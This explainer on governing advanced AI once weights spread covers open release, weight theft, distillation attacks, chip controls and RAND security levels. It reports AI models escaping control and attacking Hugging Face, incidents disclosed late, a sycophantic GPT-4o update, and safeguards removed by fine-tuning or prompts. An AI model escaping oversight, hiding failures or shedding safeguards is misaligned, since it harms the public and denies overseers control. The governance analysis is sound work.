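# Governing advanced AI once its capabilities can be copied and are widely held

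## How an AI capability is copied and spreads

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, institutions, company rules and agreements between states. Much of it concerns the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities can be misused. A model that finds security holes for a network's owner can also find them for an attacker, and many experts worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. States have controlled earlier dangerous technologies mostly by restricting things that are bulky or hard to make, such as enriched uranium. AI is harder to control mostly because a model is a computer file, which is easy to copy.

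### Weights, training and running

The file contains the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. When someone types a question, the computer uses these numbers in a series of calculations to produce an answer. Developers set the weights through training, a process that the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The model processes many examples (for a language model, trillions of fragments of text called tokens), and training adjusts the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Training is the expensive step. For frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, the data, research staff and compute (the chips and the processing time on them) can cost billions of dollars.

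To run a trained model, which is a separate job from training it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of some chips, which then compute answers. A developer trains a model once, but somebody has to pay to run it every time anyone uses it. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on new material that can change how a model behaves or add a skill. It takes far less knowledge and compute than training from scratch, and the NTIA expected that gap to widen.

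Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back without receiving the weights. These are called closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. The weights matter most for governance because whoever has them can skip the expensive step of training the model.

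### Four routes to a second holder

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other holders. It happens through open release, theft of the weights, distillation and independent reproduction. The routes transfer different things, so different people are in a position to block each one.

An open release gives the public the full model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 27 July it put the full weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The developer, or a government with power over it, can stop an open release only before it happens. Hugging Face could delete the page afterwards, but people who already had the file would go on sharing it by other means, as the NTIA notes. Some developers have also released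 models without relying on a repository. The French company Mistral AI once released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

Attackers can also steal the same file. RAND, an American research institute, has studied how to prevent this. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct methods of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study sets out five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Preventing theft is up to the developer's security staff, with whatever help their government gives them, but a defence that stops criminals may do nothing against an intelligence service.

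A thief who keeps stolen model weights private adds only one holder, but posting them online has much the same effect as an open release by the developer. Something similar happened after Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*.

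Distillation copies part of a model's behaviour without copying its weights. The distiller sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way. The technique has legitimate uses. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil company models for research. Distillation can also cost very little. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model for under $600 and called the result Alpaca. They later took it offline over safety concerns, but the Centre for Future Generations found the instructions for recreating it still available.

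The practice has since grown into an industry, if the American accounts are right. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In September 2026 three US security agencies made similar charges against six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations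 of this kind.

There are two reasons to be cautious about how much these figures prove. First, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Second, the number of exchanges measures how hard a lab tried rather than how much its model learned.

A developer can make distillation harder but cannot fully prevent it. Anthropic looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, checks the identity of account holders more strictly and shares what it finds with other companies. To evade such measures, distillers buy access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillers' requests with ordinary ones. Any customer who can read a model's answers can also save them, so a developer could be certain of stopping distillation only if it stopped selling the product.

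In independent reproduction, a second developer trains its own model to the same level. It may need only ideas about how to arrange the network, prepare the data and train efficiently, without any weights or outputs from the first developer. In a later study, RAND judged such insights harder to protect than weights because they are not held in one place, and it identified 44 ways to obtain them. Developers often publish these insights, so nobody needs to steal them. Moonshot, for example, released a technical report and three pieces of its training software along with Kimi K3. The first developer cannot stop a competent rival that works independently. Only someone who controls what the rival needs, especially chips, can slow it down.

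Real cases combine these routes, and Kimi K3 may involve three of them. Moonshot is among the companies accused of distilling American models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* credits the company's own changes to architecture, training and data with making the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. The accusation and the company's account can both be true. Moonshot then released the weights, which gave everyone who downloaded them the model's abilities, regardless of how Moonshot had developed them.

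### Copying is cheap and running is not

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. To run the model, however, an operator has to fit those 2.8 terabytes into the memory of AI chips. A common type of chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 35 of these expensive chips.

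The true figures are somewhat lower, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about four bits each. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. At that size, the model downloads in three and a half hours on the same line and needs 20 chips to hold it. It fits on an ordinary hard drive, and making a second copy costs no more than making the first.

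Kimi K3 still needs all its weights in memory, even though it uses only some of them at a time. Most of the weights are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for any one token, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time. This greatly reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 16. The operator also needs spare memory for the text that the model is working on. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of the 80-gigabyte chips, for $64 an hour. Spheron calculates that a single machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has enough memory, but that eight of the slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short. Runpod rents out the B300 machine at $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a program for serving models, recommends using several machines for real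 commercial traffic.

The cost of running a model grows with use, while copying it costs almost nothing and is paid for once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, since others cannot serve or fine-tune them. Some of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has an interest in that conclusion, though the hardware figures also support it. But an actor needs fewer resources than "well-resourced" suggests, because chips can be rented by the hour, and ten hours on the B300 machine cost $720. The hosting company Vast.ai also offers, on its page *Kimi K3*, versions compressed to one or two bits per weight that run on a single machine, usually with some loss of quality. A frontier model is still too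 large for a laptop and expensive to serve to a million customers, but a modestly funded criminal group could afford a short job, and the hardware costs would not stop a state.

### What a developer loses when the weights leave

The developer of a closed model can see what customers ask of it, change it for everybody at once, refuse to serve a particular customer, or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this control matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, the company could have published a corrected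 file but could not have made people install it.

Governments can also withdraw a model as long as its weights stay with one company. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). No authority could withdraw Kimi K3 after 27 July, because its weights were no longer held by just one company.

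Once other people have a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor how they use it, because a copy on someone else's machine sends no record back. The developer also cannot make them install updates or cut off their access by closing an account. A licence is a weak substitute for these controls, as Meta's terms forbade military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted its models anyway. The new holders can also switch off any filters that came with the model and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much harder to get when the main hosts stop offering it, but they know of no reliable way to reach the copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", because a developer can delay it but cannot undo it.

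Closed models are still not secure. Users get around their safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found were on a closed system. Because the system was closed, Anthropic could shut the accounts once it found them. A developer's loss of control can also benefit others. The NTIA observes that a hospital or bank with its own copy of a model can use it without sending confidential data to anybody, which also means the developer can't monitor that use.

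Developers lose different things when a capability spreads by the other routes. After a theft, the developer still controls its own copy but not the stolen one. After distillation or independent reproduction, the first developer loses its exclusive hold on the capability, and it can't recall the new model because that model never belonged to it.

### Technical control, governance and the binding problem

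Technical control is a holder's ability to make a model act as intended, to limit its use and to withdraw it. The term covers research on getting models to follow their developers' intentions, as well as filters, account checks and the off switch. It applies to one holder and the copies that holder has. A criminal who has downloaded a model and adapted it to his purposes may have excellent technical control over it.

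Governance means the rules, institutions and incentives that shape what many independent holders of an AI capability do. Examples include laws that require tests before release, treaties, liability rules and export licences for chips. Governance overlaps with control, since a law may require a developer to keep its off switch working, but it can still exist when nobody can switch off all the copies.

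The binding problem is the one that would leave the world unsafe even if people solved the others. Finding it means imagining each problem solved in turn and asking whether the danger remains. The four main positions on what to do about spreading capabilities differ partly over which problem is binding.

Advocates of nonproliferation want to keep the most dangerous capabilities in few hands. The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, has proposed limits on releasing high-risk models and compulsory security standards. Advocates of testing, including Özcan and colleagues, would let developers publish a model's weights only after credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Advocates of resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite any efforts to stop them, and would focus on strengthening society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. According to IISD's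 summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 gives resilience "a critical role". Advocates of wide access fear a monopoly on advanced AI more than its spread, and want as many people as possible to have the capability so that no company or government can use it to dominate the rest.

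## The argument that governance, not technical control, is the harder problem

Suppose researchers found a way to make any AI model do exactly what its holder intends and stop on command. People who regard governance as the binding problem think the world would still be in danger. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Advanced AI makes some very harmful acts cheap.
2. Many independent parties will hold it.
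3. Technical control binds only the holders who apply it.
4. Some holders will not apply it.

If all four premises are true, solving technical control does not remove the danger. The last two are hard to dispute, since new holders can strip out a developer's safeguards. These two premises cover both a criminal who has excellent control of his own copy and a careless company that barely controls its model. Most of the disagreement is about how few resources it would take to cause the harm and how many holders could do it.

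Technical control could still be very valuable even if the conclusion is correct, and the premises do not imply that governance would succeed. The claim that governance is the *harder* problem also needs a further reason: a single research team could solve control and share its method with everyone, whereas governance requires many parties with conflicting interests to agree on rules and follow them for decades.

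### A vulnerable world

The argument predates today's AI models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make and anyone could set one off with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Governments could not keep the method secret, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and they could not eliminate all glass and batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

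Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization very likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly the world's present state, in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone abhors, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

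He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring about devastation.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.
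- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe it is safe discover the risk too late. (Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that a physics experiment might create.)

The four premises mainly describe a Type 1 vulnerability. Cheap copies of AI models could also create a Type 2b vulnerability, for example if thousands of companies each supervised their AI systems less to save a little money.

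A Type 1 vulnerability can exist even if no amateur could destroy civilization alone, because how easy a destructive act must be to create one depends on how much harm the act does. Bostrom compares two teams, each with five semi-skilled people and a year to work. If such a team could build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

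Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones could allow more time to prepare. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people motivated to carry out such attacks, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number helps only if the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization lies between the old total and the new one. Nobody knows that threshold for a technology that does not exist yet; it could be one, hundreds or many thousands. That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom acknowledges that the intense surveillance such policing would involve has its own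 dangers.

None of these responses resembles technical control, which is unsurprising for a weapon made of glass and metal, since a battery works for anyone who connects it. An AI model is different because its developer can train it to refuse a request. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, examines in two essays whether that difference makes technical control viable for AI.

### Recipes for ruin

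In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and deploy, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90% of it. This condition is stricter than Bostrom's, which an expensive technology could also meet. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would speed up science in general, and Nielsen fears that it would quickly find recipes that people might have taken centuries to find, or never found.

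He expects refusals to fail because holders disagree about what a model should refuse. Armed forces and people who object to restrictions on principle will want models without the restrictions of a consumer product. Anyone else can remove the restrictions. He cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

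Some people will remove safeguards for good reasons. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, which was trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But gene therapy uses viruses to carry genes into human cells, so companies in that field have a commercial reason to train the missing knowledge back in. The developers published the model and the training code, and they warn in their paper that further training may undo the precaution.

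Much of technical control is alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Nielsen compares aligned AI to safe matches. Societies deal with fire by changing everything around the match, including building materials, fire codes and alarms. According to figures in his 2025 essay, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. Nielsen calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment". He regards law and policy as only a small part of it, so he would probably find "the governance problem" too narrow a name for his concern.

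Nielsen also argues, more provocatively, that alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway to satisfy customers, while protecting third parties earns no revenue. He says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

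The history shows that one alignment method helped to sell a product, but not how much later the race would have started without it, and Nielsen offers no estimate. The claim also matters less to the main argument than its prominence in his essays suggests, because all four premises could still be true if alignment research had no effect on the pace of AI.

### Loss of control in systems built on open weights

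Deliberate misuse is only part of the problem. In 2025, writers on AI safety forums began to argue that nobody has a plan for loss of control in systems that other people build on open weights. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and the operator cannot stop it. Research on preventing it generally assumes that the operator wants to stay in control and will accept the burden of precautions such as monitoring the system or limiting what it can reach. Someone who downloads a model does not have to do any of this, and can give it tools, money, an internet connection and a goal, and leave it running. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up a primitive agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

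Researchers usually answer this worry by arguing that closed models are ahead of open ones, so dangerous behaviour should appear first inside a large company, which would warn everyone in time for governments to prevent open releases. Every step could fail. The company might keep quiet, and experts might disagree about whether its evidence was serious. Another developer might publish its weights anyway, and a worldwide ban could take longer to negotiate than open models take to catch up. A model that looked harmless at release may also become harmful later, as other people find better ways to fine-tune it and equip it with tools.

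*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the standard answer. Its author estimates that closed models lead by about six months. If those models are aligned, they can use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and the author expects the balance to favour defenders even afterwards. This is a reasonable reply to the threat of a rogue system weaker than the systems guarding against it. But it depends on the leading companies having solved control, and the author says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

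### The arithmetic of many holders

Even if each holder of a dangerous capability is unlikely to cause a disaster, the combined risk can be high. Suppose 1,000 parties hold the capability and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that no party causes a disaster that year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

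Suppose ten of the holders are reckless or malicious and each carry a 5% yearly risk, while the other 990 carry none. The combined yearly risk is still about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

| Holders and their yearly risk | Yearly risk of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0.1% each | 63% |
| 990 at 0.1% each, ten at 5% each | 78% |
| 990 at zero, ten at 5% each | 40% |
| 990 at zero, ten at 0.5% each | 5% |

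If the 990 willing holders apply technical control perfectly, the annual risk falls from 78% to 40% (second and third rows). That is a large gain, but at 40% a year the chance of a disaster within five years is 92%. The last row shows the effect of outside defences that prevent nine in ten of the disasters the bad holders would otherwise cause.

Bostrom makes a similar point about people. He argues that if a randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting mass destruction, it almost follows from the law of large numbers that a big enough group will include some who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would pursue it whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

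Multiplying the probabilities assumes that what happens to one holder does not change the odds for the others. But many holders may run copies of the same model and share its flaws. One attack may also inspire others, or frighten governments into a crackdown that makes everyone safer. When failures cluster, more years pass without a disaster, but the years with disasters are worse.

Without the assumption of independence, the yearly risk from 1,000 equal holders could be anywhere from 0.1%, if they all fail together or not at all, to 100%, if no two ever fail in the same year. With ten bad holders, it must lie between 5% and 50%. The 63% figure therefore depends heavily on independence, but a few reckless holders are dangerous either way.

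It is also very uncertain whether anyone could cause catastrophic harm with few resources, and the answer is the same for all holders. If there is a 50% chance that it is possible, the 40% risk falls to 20%.

### Whether ruin is cheap

Nielsen agrees that nobody yet knows a recipe for ruin and says the case for worrying rests partly on toy models and rules of thumb. Nuclear weapons show why knowledge alone may not be enough. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said he knew of a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the fissile material is so hard to get. Advice from an AI model would not remove that kind of bottleneck.

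Biology may have fewer bottlenecks, but past attackers have mostly been incompetent. *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median death toll among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the essay predicts that governments will panic and ban everything as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills even two people. It acknowledges that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast. Such a ban would also come too late for the copies that people had already downloaded.

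Past attackers' failures are also less reassuring if they failed for lack of skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. It attacked several times with sarin and other chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people and harming thousands, far fewer than it hoped. Nielsen worries that AI will increase the "supply of apocalyptic competence". We can't tell from history how much difference that would make, because no group like Aum has yet had an expert adviser that could answer unlimited questions. The premise that mass destruction will be easy to cause is the weakest of the four, since it is plausible for biology but unproven.

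### Whether safe holders could protect everyone

Well-controlled AI systems might protect everyone from badly controlled ones by finding security holes before attackers do, detecting outbreaks early and helping to design vaccines. Nielsen doubts that this would happen fast enough, because new defences often need a coordinated response across society, and institutions change more slowly than technology. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between computer security and biology. But even where defenders have the advantage, good technical control only supplies the tools. Getting defences paid for and installed everywhere, including in places that no company profits from protecting, is a problem of governance.

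In the extreme case, one organisation's aligned superintelligence becomes so dominant that it can stop everyone else's. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has pointed out that alignment would then be the right goal. Nielsen grants that control matters in this scenario, but he still thinks extra effort should go elsewhere because the market already supplies so much alignment work. The argument for putting governance first assumes that many actors hold advanced AI, so it does not apply here. But many people would regard a single holder whom nobody else can check as a different kind of disaster.

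### Control is still unsolved at the source

The argument assumes that someone has solved technical control. In 2026, the companies with the most money to spend on the problem had not solved it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the model repository Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the technical reports that OpenAI and two outside research firms published the following month.

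OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks, in limited internal use, failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the company had not discovered or disclosed those two until months later.

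A serious failure of this sort could cause a disaster even if only one company held the model. That undermines any version of the argument in which technical control is nearly solved and governance is the only hard part left. The incidents also exposed a gap in the rules. OpenAI said in a statement about another incident that there is not yet a "clear standard for how to report misalignment" (reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

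Governance also depends on technical control in a more basic way, because a law can only require methods that exist. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers AI systems that would themselves hold governing authority, and concludes that people's ability to shut them down needs a technical guarantee as well as a legal one. Ordinary regulation also needs technical methods that work. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, so requiring those tests by law would not have revealed the failures either.

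### When each problem binds

Whether control or governance is the main problem depends on how far a capability has spread and how much harm it makes easy. While only a few developers hold a powerful system and cannot reliably control it, the main problem is control. Rules can make those developers wait, but waiting achieves little unless somebody uses the time to find better methods of control. Once thousands of parties hold a capability that makes mass killing easy, the main problem is governance, because better methods help only where people choose to use them. If catastrophe turns out to be hard to cause, or defences turn out to be strong, widely held models may cause crimes and accidents that existing institutions can handle. The greatest danger would then come from the few most powerful systems, and control would again be the main problem.

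Running a model costs much more than copying it, so the number of actors who can use a copied model to cause a given harm also depends on how much computing that harm requires. Getting advice on making a weapon takes only a few hours on a rented machine, whereas running thousands of AI agents at once takes more chips than most people can get. Governance may therefore be the harder problem for biological weapons, while technical control is still the harder problem for AI takeover.

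One reason to think governance is the harder problem is that even perfect technical control would not make up for poor governance, unless one holder of advanced AI dominated all the others. Perfect governance could make up for poor control, because everyone could agree not to build or run systems they cannot control, though they would lose the benefits of those systems. But perfect governance has no precedent, and imperfect governance needs working control methods that its rules can require. Those methods do the most good if they exist before a capability spreads, when a few developers can adopt them and a government can still reach every copy.

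## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

Nonproliferation aims to keep a dangerous capability at the early stage, when few developers have it and a government can still reach every copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the main case for it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI that can engineer pathogens or hack power grids and water systems should be restricted.

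### Why a delay is worth having

The case for scarcity starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A developer who keeps the weights private for a year and finds that the fears about the model were groundless can still publish them, though the world has lost a year of benefits, while a developer who publishes first and finds that the fears were justified cannot undo the release. When the evidence is poor and the possible harm is mass death, it makes sense to prefer the mistake that people can still correct. This reasoning gives little support for withholding a model whose worst likely use is fraud, because losing a year of its benefits may do more harm than the fraud would.

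Restriction also looks feasible. Few companies can pay the billions that a frontier model costs, so a rule on releases has to bind those companies rather than millions of users. Klyman and Piliero (2024) doubt that this will work in *AI and the A-bomb*, noting that companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. But most notable models are not frontier models, and the rule needs to cover other developers only as they catch up.

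Nonproliferation can be useful even if it is temporary. Suppose ten reckless holders each carry a 5% yearly risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in six months is about 23%. If strong defences will be ready by a fixed date, keeping the capability from those holders for six more months avoids that risk. If nobody uses the time to build defences, the delay only postpones the danger.

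### What *Superintelligence Strategy* would deny, and to whom

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They accept that both the United States and China will have advanced AI. They propose controls on chips, weights and access to models.

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory and check that chips written off as broken or obsolete were out of use. Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, can also estimate a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and several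 known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The firmware could then disable a chip that had left its permitted area or had not received a periodic authorisation code. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

They want companies to guard their weights against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They want filters and identity checks on models that people use over the internet, so that a known virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm.

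Each control depends on the others, since a capability can leak by any route left open. RAND left openly released models out of its study of weight security because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the main difficulty is governance. They argue that adding location checks to chips is a well-defined technical task, whereas enforcing export controls and countering insider threats require continuous work.

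### Sabotage between rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence to restrain the major powers. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start with spying and covert tampering with training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missiles. If every state expects this, none should race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

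Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose. It would not have worked on Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted an apocalypse. Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce is meant to deny such groups the means to attempt one. The major powers could cooperate on this out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian stocks of enriched uranium and chemical weapons because it, too, did not want terrorists to get them.

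The strategy's weak point is that it relies on each major power to guard its own dangerous models. If China is allowed to have a model with an expert virologist's abilities, terrorists can get it as soon as one Chinese company publishes the weights. The strategy therefore depends on a ban on such releases, and no such ban exists. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights sixteen months after the strategy appeared. A ban would also need an agreed test of virological skill. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems already outscored experts on many virology benchmarks. If such scores were the test, some open models may already be over the limit, although a good score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

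### Guarding the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study and defined each security level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard security products, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of access, outside reviews |
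| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

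Limits on outgoing data work because the file is so large. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need 18 days to copy Kimi K3 instead of a few hours, which would give the security team much more time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it would be very effective with little downside, while others thought it would stop nobody and badly disrupt legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. Some believed the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

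RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, is a draft standard for that level. It assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The model's weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and staff would move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. A company could not sell access to a model on a disconnected network, so the draft is mainly for a developer whose best model is valuable because it does AI research inside the company.

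The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Much of the technology is unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. Their ten most important tasks include a tamper-proof hardware module for weights and wider use of chips that protect data during computation. The paper discloses that some contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations.

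### What the laboratories reach in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that RAND had assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story and Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to the company's internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had called highly skilled insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had added that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

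Less information is available about other companies. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* records that Google DeepMind claimed level 2. A company that writes its own security standard can always weaken it before having to meet it. The post criticises Anthropic for excluding some insider threats from its standard just before it had to comply, presumably because it could not meet the old version.

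Two incidents in 2026 also suggest that defences were weak. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April, on the day its limited release began. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts in July. Neither source describes a theft of model weights, which would have required getting past further defences.

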